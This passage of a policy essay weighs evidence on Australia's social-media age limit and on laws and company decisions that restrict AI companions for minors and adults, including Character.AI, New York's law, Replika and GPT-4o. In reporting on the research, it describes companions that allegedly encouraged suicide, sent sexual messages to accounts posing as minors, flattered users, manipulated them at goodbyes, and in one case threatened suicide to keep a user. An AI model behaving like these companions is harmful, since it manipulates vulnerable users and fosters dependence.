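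The law's supporters can argue more convincingly that it has changed what people regard as normal. The share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. Some parents who had already refused to let their children have accounts said the law made it easier to say no. This benefit doesn't depend on how well the platforms check ages. The regulator cautions that publicity and other events may have caused some of the change in attitudes. Adherence among 14- and 15-year-olds seems to have fallen after the regulator's survey, so changing attitudes were not enough to keep them off social media.

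The minimum age may have a greater effect on younger children who have not yet opened an account. A 15-year-old who leaves social media leaves friends who are already there, while a ten-year-old may never join if few classmates do. It will take several years to find out, and a survey of current teenagers would miss most of the benefit.

The government has tried to make companies comply. In March 2026 the regulator began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In June the government said it would double the maximum fine. By October the maximum was A$109.2 million, and the regulator could demand internal documents and question current and former employees, according to InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said that month that the regulator was preparing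 a case against all five services, but it had not yet filed one (Stanciuc, *Australia set to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, Bloomberg reports*, 2026). Legal challenges by opponents of the rule were due to be heard in November, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*.

### Building an evaluation into the rule

Australia acted before it had good evidence, but it then did more than most governments to collect it. It surveyed children before the rule began, so it doesn't have to rely on what they remember. It scheduled further surveys at six, 12 and 24 months, along with interviews and data from children's phones, and the law requires an independent review. The regulator also looked for side effects and found that parents were losing track of what their children did.

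The regulator that enforces the rule also evaluates it, which gives the regulator a reason to blame companies for poor results. However, outside academics advised on the evaluation's design and reviewed the report, and the regulator published figures unfavorable to the rule.

A more serious weakness is the lack of a comparison group, which larger surveys won't fix. Researchers could compare children just under 16 with those just over, but the two groups share classrooms and friends, so a rule for one also affects the other. The government could have largely avoided this problem by starting in a few regions, as China could have done with its gaming limits.

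Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have all moved towards laws similar to Australia's. If the laws take effect at different times and each country asks children the same questions beforehand, researchers will be able to compare children of the same age under different rules.

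## Closing AI companions to minors

Teenagers had used social media for almost twenty years before Australia set its minimum age. Companies and legislators have restricted AI companions much sooner. Character.AI, a service where people chat with characters other users have created, opened to the public in 2022 and closed its open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. A New York ban on twelve companion-like features for minors takes effect in January 2027, and a bill before the US Senate would bar minors from using companions altogether. Restrictions this early have to rest on thin evidence, and very little of it comes from minors.

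### How many minors use them

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions vary because a companion can be a dedicated app or an ordinary chatbot that someone treats as a friend. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for limits on companions, ran the survey. *From Bans to Recalls*, by the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026), cites a narrower figure from the same survey, in which 33% had used a chatbot for personal interaction such as emotional support, friendship or romance.

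She also cites a Pew survey in which only 64% of teenagers used chatbots of any kind and 9% used Character.AI. If both surveys are right, many of the three-quarters had probably tried a companion once or twice and stopped.

Friendship seems to be a small part of how teenagers use AI. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared Reddit forums for parents with forums for teenagers, and both groups discussed AI as a friend less than any other use. Teenagers who had a chatbot friend often wrote that they lacked human friends. People who post on Reddit aren't typical, so these posts can't show how many teenagers depend on a companion. Nobody seems to have a good estimate.

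### Evidence of harm

The most serious claims involve deaths. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI after he died by suicide. Bernstein writes that the boy's AI companion had encouraged him to take his own life. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws — while pushing for loopholes* (McQue, 2026) reports that a Colorado girl called Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several lawsuits of this kind, so no court has decided whether a companion caused these deaths.

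A count of deaths among users means little without an estimate of how many would have died anyway. Roughly 1,500 Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide each year. If 9% of them use Character.AI, the same share as among teenagers in general, about 135 of its users in that age group would die by suicide each year even if the service had no effect. The known cases are compatible with a dangerous product, a harmless one or even a protective one. Chat logs are better evidence because they can contain examples of a chatbot answering a suicidal child in a way no competent adult would, but they can't establish what the child would have done without it.

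Tests with fake accounts show what companions can say. In 2025 two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, had adults pose as children on Character.AI and recorded 669 harmful exchanges in 50 hours. Bernstein cites their report as evidence that chatbots engaged in simulated sexual acts with minors' accounts. Adults looking for bad behaviour will find more of it than most teenagers do, but some teenagers encounter it without seeking it out. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, describes a chatbot that continued using sexual language after a user said during role-play that they were underage.

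Lawsuits and tests provide little evidence about ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey had slightly lower well-being, by about 0.08 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intensity, after adjusting for their well-being a year earlier.

The study's abstract attributes this link mainly to lower in-person contact, but time with other people accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.08 coefficient. The remaining 0.06 was not statistically significant, though that does not show that it is zero. More importantly, the researchers measured this chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so a bad year could have led people both to see their friends less and to talk to a chatbot more. Use in the first survey did not directly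 predict well-being in the second. The main results adjust for age but do not include a separate estimate for minors.

Unhappy people may use chatbots more, but random assignment keeps this from distorting an experiment's results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games turned out to be more habit-forming. Three weeks is too short to detect slow damage to social skills, which is Bernstein's main worry about children.

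### Evidence of benefit

The same trial also found that the companion didn't reduce loneliness, though Zhang and colleagues note that other experiments have found short-term reductions. In a 2024 survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Nobody can check what would have happened to those students otherwise. The lawsuits have the same weakness, so anyone who counts one set of stories as evidence should probably count the other.

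Minors' accounts are more mixed than either campaign suggests. Teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* described getting emotional and creative support from companions. Some objected to a total ban but wanted sensible limits on sexual material. *I am here for you* (2025) finds that chatbots with a relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. Companions may help these teenagers more than others, harm them more, or both.

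The measured effects of AI companions come from studies that didn't single out minors. The evidence about minors is mostly lawsuits, tests using fake accounts, surveys of how often they use companions, and online posts. No study seems to have randomly assigned teenagers to use an AI companion or go without one and followed them for a year.

### Character.AI shuts its chats

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and limit their chat time until then. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reported that the company was under pressure from lawmakers and facing many lawsuits. According to Sherwood News' *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, some of the heaviest young users got a few extra weeks of hour-long chats. Minors could still use Stories,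 a feature that lets them make choices in a guided narrative.

Some minors grieved the loss of their chatbots. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes a 13-year-old who was losing "the memories I had with these bots" and another teenager who cried for days. As with the protests over kratom, the grief shows that users valued what they were losing, but not that it was good for them.

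In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed Reddit posts before and after 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 on which a platform changed or removed a companion, including this closure. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards. On several measures, the rise was larger when users lost more of what had sustained the relationship, and when the platform gave them less help with the transition.

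The average may exaggerate how upsetting such changes usually are. Do and colleagues included a change only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly, unless the platform had removed the companion completely. The posts also can't show whether anyone came to harm, or how long the distress lasted for people who stopped posting. Still, anyone restricting companions to prevent suicides should treat a rise in suicidal language as a warning.

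No published data appear to show where Character.AI's young users went. Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic, doesn't report figures for under-18s. Character.AI presumably knows how many minors' accounts became inactive, but it can't see what those users did on other apps. No law required its competitors to restrict minors too, so a teenager could install another companion right away.

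Some minors probably kept using the service after the ban. While the ban was still being prepared, Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, wrote that the service only asked for a date of birth, which users could easily fake. The company has since promised better age checks, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that, anecdotally, young people still get in. Pew's 9% could serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of the closure. If Pew repeated its question and also asked about other companions, it would get a rough idea of how many teenagers had stopped, switched to another one or lied about their age.

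### New York's twelve features

New York chose to restrict what a chatbot does instead of who may talk to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026. As the legislature passed it, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features, which fall into five groups:

- *Posing as a person.* The chatbot suggests that it, or a character it plays, is human, alive or has human emotions, or it deceives minors about being a machine.
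- *Claiming a relationship.* It implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user or is an authority figure. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.
- *Emotional pull.* It gives personal opinions or makes emotional appeals, flatters the user, asks unprompted questions about feelings, or puts engagement ahead of its safety rules.
- *Personal memory.* It uses information about the user's health or personal life from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago.
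- *Dangerous content.* It promotes suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encourages secrecy or isolation, or produces sexually explicit material.

The law covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes ChatGPT as well as companions. It exempts tools that businesses use internally. It also exempts customer-service tools and research or technical assistants, but only if they cannot talk about anything else. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

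The law tries to remove the most dangerous form of a product and leave the rest, like the federal order that banned concentrated 7-OH but not kratom leaf. A 14-year-old in New York will still be able to ask a chatbot about photosynthesis, but it will no longer be allowed to act as her boyfriend. Hochul intended that restriction, but some of the wording also covers much milder behaviour. A chatbot could not play Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson, because Lincoln was human, or tell a pupil which of two poems it prefers. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum doubts that anyone can tell "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

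The rule on memory could even make a chatbot less safe. Suppose a girl writes on Monday night that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks a question that would seem harmless from anyone else. A literal reading of the law forbids the chatbot from using what she said on Monday, because it concerns her mental health and comes from an earlier session. Under the same reading, the chatbot also can't ask how she is feeling if that goes beyond a direct response to her question. The attorney general may be able to fix this in regulations, or might never enforce the law in such a case, but a cautious company could still follow the literal wording.

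### What the law does to adults

The New York law lets a company offer a listed feature only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and doesn't know that the user is a minor. An adult whose age the company hasn't checked therefore gets the same restricted chatbot as a child. The law firm Fox Rothschild points out that most other companion laws apply only when a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18.

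The company can't simply take a user's word that they are an adult. Until the state issues detailed rules, the company has to offer at least two ways to prove age, and at least one must either work without a government document or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gives companies only about two months to prepare.

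The burden on adults could be trivial or considerable, depending on which age checks the state accepts. In the experiment with R-rated film clips, about half of adults completed a face scan and only about a quarter uploaded an identity document. If New Yorkers do the same, a large share of them could end up with a chatbot that can't recall earlier conversations, such as one about a diabetes diagnosis. But OpenAI already estimates ChatGPT users' ages from how they use their accounts, and asks for a selfie from adults it has mistaken for minors. If New York accepts this method, most adults may notice no change.

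Under this law, adults who prove their age regain access to every listed feature, including the dangerous ones. That seems an odd result for a chatbot that encourages suicide, though other laws may still apply.

The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, opposed an earlier version of the bill. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, it warned that if companies withdrew these tools, poorer students who use AI instead of a private tutor would suffer most. That would be a serious loss, but the law doesn't require it, since an AI tutor can explain algebra without pretending to be a friend. A stronger objection is that the law might prevent an AI tutor from remembering that a pupil is dyslexic.

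### The GUARD Act and rival bills

The federal GUARD Act would go further and ban AI companions for everyone under 18. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill would require age verification for all chatbots, not only companions, Northwestern University's Medill news service reported.

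The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to none on 30 April 2026. The full Senate had not voted on it by the end of June, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), and does not seem to have voted since. None of the several rival bills appears to have become law.

| Bill | Main approach to chatbots and minors | Progress in 2026 |
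|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban on companions | Passed Senate committee in April |
| KIDS Act | Crisis referrals and public education, within a wider online safety package | Passed the House in June |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental controls, including time limits | Introduced in April |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Rules on safety, privacy and parental control | Introduced in June |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Self-reported age and protective settings | Introduced in July |

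The House and Senate disagree on children's safety rules. Before the House passed its package, Senator Richard Blumenthal called the House version of the rules "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported.

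McQue reports that technology companies are trying to get states to exempt some of their key products from chatbot rules. If they succeed, a restriction could move teenagers to products that were exempted because of lobbying, whether or not those products are the safest.

### Are these bans really recalls?

Bernstein thinks people resist such bills partly because they misunderstand them. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, while a software company can release a companion to millions of children and wait for complaints. She would like companions to need approval before release, but because many are already on sale, she thinks recall is more urgent. She argues that bills like the GUARD Act already work as recalls because they take an unsafe product away from minors until its maker has redesigned it.

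A recall can be temporary. The FDA initially rejects more than a third of drug applications, with a letter explaining the problems, and most companies that reapply eventually succeed. A companion should be even easier to fix, because its maker can change it remotely, as carmakers now do with faulty software. Bernstein also argues that no company can make its product safer alone, because it would lose users to competitors that maximise engagement. Character.AI's closure to minors is a partial counterexample, though the company acted only after families sued it.

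She makes the familiar argument for acting now, that popular products become harder to restrict. She points to the distress of adults whose companions changed after an update, and expects children to find a later restriction more painful than an early one. This is a good reason to prevent new attachments, but restricting companions now would cause the same distress to teenagers who are already attached.

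The comparison with recalls works best for specific defects. If a companion sends sexual messages to a 13-year-old, the company can fix the fault and testers can check the fix. New York's law partly resembles such a recall, since a chatbot without the twelve features can stay on the market. But Bernstein also wants companies to demonstrate that companions don't disrupt children's social development before the products return. Researchers would need years to show this, and they would have to study children who use companions.

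A ban could then block the evidence needed to lift it, as Schedule I did for MDMA. New York's law contains no exemption for a trial in which minors use a chatbot with the listed features. Bernstein does envisage companies running limited tests of recalled products, and a legislature could allow this by exempting supervised trials and naming the body that would judge the results. Without such provisions, a ban is unlikely to work as the recall its supporters hope for.

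In 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have prohibited AI companions for minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of harm, because he thought it might amount to a total ban. In September 2026 he signed a law under which companies must assess the dangers their chatbots pose to minors, document what they did to remove them, and let an outside auditor check the work. Companies can meet that burden of proof, but even a good audit of known risks may miss the slow effects that worry Bernstein.

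### The critics

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes a broader policy, a ban on all AI chatbots for children. In *Government Has a Choice*, he argues that such a ban would require age checks across a growing range of services, restrict young people's right to receive information, and deprive them of help with schoolwork and disabilities. He also argues that it has no successful precedent. Most importantly, he predicts that a teenager who can't use ChatGPT or Claude is likely to turn to a model running on a laptop or an offshore service with no safety team.

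Geist cites no data on how many would do this. His reasoning also applies less well to a ban limited to companions, because the major assistants he considers relatively safe would remain available. Such a ban might even lead some teenagers to switch to them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is more concerned about everyone else's privacy. EFF's Joe Mullin argues on Techdirt that the KIDS Act would push companies to check all users' ages, despite a clause stating that this isn't required. The bill sets different rules for different services, and he expects companies to protect themselves by applying the strictest checks everywhere. That seems plausible, given the sums at stake, but the loss of privacy depends heavily on how intrusive the checks are.

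*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from the technology think tank ITIF, makes the broadest case against restriction. It argues that bans would cut young people off from support when no adult is available and expose adults to privacy risks. ITIF prefers parental controls and an optional setting that would let parents mark a device as a child's. The setting would spare most adults an age check, but it would not protect a child whose parents never turn it on.

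ITIF also defends flattering chatbots, citing a study in *Science* in which people preferred them even when the chatbots gave bad advice. Bernstein cites the same study as evidence of harm, because they also made people more dependent and less willing to repair conflicts. People's preference for a product is usually some evidence that it benefits them, but it is weak evidence when they like the product because it tells them they are right.

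ITIF is funded partly by large technology companies, which is some reason for caution. The EFF is funded mostly by individuals and foundations, and Geist holds a publicly funded university chair. Bernstein worked on her proposal during a residency paid for by the Rockefeller Foundation and a sabbatical from Seton Hall University. None of this settles who is right, and the critics' best arguments don't depend on their funding.

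### What teenagers might use instead

Whether a ban on companions reduces harm depends partly on the relative harm, *k*, of three main alternatives.

*General assistants* are the easiest to reach. The largest companies have safety teams, and some treat minors differently, so *k* may well be below 1. But parents in California blame ChatGPT for the death of their 16-year-old son, and eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children. A teenager can also ask an assistant to play a companion, so the difference between the two products may be small.

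Offshore companion apps could be much worse if their makers ignore complaints and allow sexual content. Bernstein replies that Apple and Google could remove them from their app stores, and that payment companies could refuse to serve them. This would probably stop many casual users, but it wouldn't stop someone from opening a free companion in a web browser. Large adult websites outside the United States have stayed popular while ignoring state laws.

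*Downloadable models* run on the user's own computer, so no company sees the conversation. This protects a teenager's privacy, and there is no business reason to keep her talking all night. But some of these models have few safeguards, and nobody can step in if a conversation turns dangerous. Installing one takes some effort, which probably limits how many teenagers use them.

Nobody seems to have measured *k* for any of these, or how many teenagers would choose each. Australia's social media rule provides little evidence, because children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly after it began. Some teenagers would spend the time with friends instead, which would be the best outcome. But others use a companion because they have no friends to talk to, and a ban would not give them any.

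### Putting numbers in the formula

The terms of the net-gain formula are in poor shape for companions:

| Term | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Average harm, *h* | Small or none in most users, with possible severe harm to a few |
| Benefit, *b* | No average effect on loneliness in one short trial, but some users report a lot |
| Those who stop, *r*, or move, *s* | Unmeasured |
| Relative harm, *k* | Unmeasured, perhaps below 1 for assistants and above 1 for unmoderated apps |
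| Fixed costs, *F* | Distress at the closure, plus age checks that could be cheap or intrusive |

An example with invented numbers can at least show which of these gaps matters most. Suppose 100 teenagers use companions and each gets a benefit of 1. General assistants are half as harmful as companions and give 0.7 of the benefit, while unmoderated apps are three times as harmful and give the same benefit as companions. Under the second policy, most teenagers stay with a redesigned companion that is 0.4 times as harmful as the original and gives 0.7 of the benefit. Fixed costs are 5 under either policy.

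| | Ban companions | Remove the riskiest features |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 35 | 5 |
| Move to a general assistant | 25 | 0 |
| Use the redesigned companion | 0 | 70 |
| Move to an unmoderated app | 10 | 10 |
| Carry on with a false age | 30 | 15 |
| Harm prevented | 27.5h | 27h |
| Forgone benefit | 42.5 | 26 |
| Break-even harm | 1.73 | 1.15 |

The two policies prevent almost the same amount of harm, but teenagers lose much less under the second, which removes features. This advantage would disappear if the second policy's fixed costs rose from 5 to about 21. That could happen under a law like New York's, which also covers general assistants and so affects many adults who have never wanted a companion. A narrower law, or an age check that most adults never notice, would preserve the advantage.

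Whether either policy reduces total harm depends on the ten teenagers who move to unmoderated apps. If those apps were about six times as harmful as the original companion, instead of the assumed three times, either policy would increase total harm. Even at three times, either policy could increase total harm if these ten are the most vulnerable users.

A company that closes a service can probably reduce this risk. Do and colleagues found that users reacted worse when platforms gave them less help with the transition. Longer notice, a way to save old conversations and a referral to a person or a safer service might therefore ease teenagers' distress and leave fewer of them looking for a substitute. Character.AI could have tested this by giving randomly chosen groups of minors different amounts of notice and support, then asking them a few months later what they were using.

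## Taking a companion away from adults who already use it

People who want to bar teenagers from AI companions can argue that children are bad at judging the risks. That argument is much weaker for adults, many of whom have already chosen to use one. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, cites a poll in which 27% of Americans used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. Some people have talked to the same companion for years, and taking it away can hurt them more than never offering it would have.

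Suppose, using invented numbers, that a companion gives each user a benefit of 1 a year and does harm of 1.5 a year, and that losing it causes distress equal to 3. Keeping it from someone who has never tried it prevents a net harm of 0.5 a year. Taking it from a current user prevents the same net harm but causes the distress at the start, so the removal takes six years to make up for it. If the harm were 4 a year, it would take one year. A harm that justifies closing a product to new users may therefore not justify taking it from existing ones.

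Companies create some of this attachment deliberately. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) studied 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions' messages coaxed them to keep talking and expressed a need for care, and one companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) audited leading apps and found manipulation in more than a third of the replies to users' goodbyes. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that these relationships have no natural endpoint, so one may last until the company ends it. Losing an attachment still hurts when a company has engineered it, but that engineering is a good reason to stop the company from creating more such attachments.

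### Replika's erotic role-play

Replika is an American companion app whose users can choose a friend, mentor or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the app's maker, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The order followed press reports that the app endangered minors and emotionally vulnerable people, according to Allen & Overy's *Italy*. Replika had no age checks at the time, and the authority later fined Luka €5 million, according to EDPB's *AI*.

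The order applied only to Italy. Luka strengthened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, worldwide and without warning. Companions that had flirted with their users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions. By then, adults in other countries had gone several weeks without a feature they had paid for, because of a measure meant largely to protect Italian children.

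*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts that were posted to Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023.

| Reddit posts about Replika | Before the removal | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Share mentioning mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |
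| Share mentioning refunds | 0.10% | 3.30% |

The negative share rose from about 25% to 38%. It did not rise over the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the reaction.

The number of grieving users is harder to estimate. Only 3,784 people wrote these posts, about one for every 660 of Replika's 2.5 million active users, and angry customers are more likely to post than contented ones. After the removal, 321 posts mentioned refunds and 63 mentioned mental health problems. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad, and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

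Surveys of Replika users suggest that committed users would feel the loss of a companion deeply. In one, 101 users rated themselves as closer to Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. In another, 120 users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite car or app, but less than a pet. The researchers recruited these people from forums for Replika users, so casual users would probably care less.

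### GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and cut most users off from GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth and flattery. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company changed course within 24 hours and restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, having announced the date on 29 January.

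OpenAI (2026) said it had brought back GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that by January the company considered its newer models good enough to replace GPT-4o, which only 0.1% of users still chose on any given day. This percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was, because free users had no access to the model by then and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

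Huiqian Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts by users who campaigned for GPT-4o under the hashtag #Keep4o. Some users had built the model into their work, while others regarded it as a companion and felt grief and betrayal. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. Lai also found that having no choice about the switch away from GPT-4o helped turn complaints into protests. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which classified about 57,000 posts, also found users discussing companionship, creative work, practical help and their distrust of OpenAI.

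De Freitas and his colleagues later compared the two removals using 54,861 Reddit posts. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. The earlier paper had a Replika baseline of about 25% rather than 13%, so the size of the increase seems to depend on how researchers classify posts. The reaction to GPT-5 may have been smaller because OpenAI advertised the launch in advance, but most people also use ChatGPT for things other than companionship.

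Many users called the newer models "cold" or "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, disputes in its title that the models had become less empathetic. Users may instead have been mourning a particular personality. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that people experience an update as a loss when it changes too many of the traits by which they recognise a companion. If so, a better model may not console them. When De Freitas and colleagues asked companion users to imagine an update that only improved their companion's language skills, expected mourning rose from 14 to 21 on a 100-point scale.

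### China's rule on emotional dependence

A Chinese regulation on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. It forbids companies from encouraging emotional dependence and from offering virtual partners to minors. At least two large platforms responded by removing companions that users had created, for adults as well as minors.

凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) ("My AI lover disappeared this summer") describes a graduate student who learned of the removal on 3 July, 12 days beforehand. Users took screenshots of years of conversation, or exported chat logs of a million characters or more and loaded them into programs on their own computers. Others told Sixth Tone that they felt an "emotional void" (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026). Nobody has counted how many users moved their companions to private programs, but the rule may have moved those who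 did from a supervised service to an unsupervised one.

### Benefit, dependence or both

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a Reddit post by a married man who had used a chatbot app to role-play as a prince protected by a female knight. The role-play gave him peace and comfort, but he thought about it constantly, and he uninstalled the app for the sake of his wife and children. Afterwards he felt "empty" and "broken". He had apparently enjoyed the app and struggled to control his use of it. His distress at losing it doesn't show that he was wrong to stop.

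Questionnaires can count missing a chatbot as a sign of dependence. The emotional dependence scale in Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) partly measures distress at being separated from the chatbot. A happily married person who misses their spouse would also show some dependence by that measure. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* separates grief at losing a source of support from signs of addiction, such as loss of control and continued use despite harm. According to a systematic review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, the evidence does not establish dependence on companions as a clinical disorder.

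Researchers could learn more from what users did before the removal and how they fared long afterwards.

| Question | Answer that suggests lost benefit | Answer that suggests dependence |
|---|---|---|
| How are users some months later? | Worse off than similar users who kept their companion | Better off than them |
| How had their use changed? | It kept pace with their enjoyment | It grew while they enjoyed it less |
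| Had they tried to cut down? | No, or they managed it easily | Repeatedly, without success |
| What would they have paid for? | To keep the companion | For help to stop using it |

The existing data cover much too short a period. Do and colleagues measured distress for two weeks after 19 of the companion changes they had collected, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. The odds that a post expressed anxiety immediately rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%. The extra loneliness among users who got no practical help shrank by almost 4% a day, fast enough to disappear in about ten days. The researchers did not detect a similar decline in suicidal language.

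Distress that fades after users lose a companion doesn't show that the companion was bad for them. People recover from the death of someone who was good for them, just as they recover from an addiction. Finding out whether the companion was harmful therefore requires a comparison with similar users who kept it. OpenAI could have made that comparison by letting a randomly chosen half of GPT-4o's remaining users keep the model for another six months and asking both groups how they were.

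### What the trials found

The most favourable evidence comes from earlier experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. A conversation with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching YouTube did. In a week-long study, the companion kept reducing loneliness from day to day. This is good evidence of short-term relief, but even daily relief may not make someone less lonely over a year.

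Longer trials are less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the three-week comparison with word games, found no overall effect on loneliness, but people with a companion had a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. They may have become more eager to see people, or the chatbot may have left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

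*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The trial compared text with two kinds of voice, and personal conversations with other tasks. People assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. They chose how much to use it, though, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

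In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with others, partly because they asked people for help with tasks they would have given to AI. Two weeks after they started using AI again, they were still less lonely than the one-day group. But 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, and all of them knew they would get it back, so someone who loses an AI companion after three years may react quite differently.

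Researchers at Aalto University followed people for longer but could not assign them at random. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit posts from before and after people began using Replika, and also drew on interviews. The language of the nearly 2,000 Replika users analyzed showed more signs of distress over time, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. One of the researchers, Talayeh Aledavood, thinks companions make human relationships seem harder by comparison, so people gradually stop reaching out. If she is right, the people most harmed by a companion may also have the fewest friends to turn to when they lose it.

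### Judgement and secrecy

Many adults hide their use of AI companions. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a participant said the worst part of having an AI partner was that "you can't tell anyone", and another felt ashamed after watching videos that mocked people like her. A user interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) deleted a post about a companion within two hours because strangers had called them psychotic. The user had also received death threats. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) preferred private forums for this reason, although several had told relatives, friends or colleagues.

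*If I Can See You* (2026) reports a similar fear, that others will assume a user can't form human relationships. *Digital Companionship* (2025) argues that the stigma may be misplaced, because the people it studied used chatbots in addition to human company. All of these studies rely on people willing to talk to a researcher, so they probably miss the most secretive users. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how outsiders judge companion users, like the one that compared reactions to casual and problem gamers.

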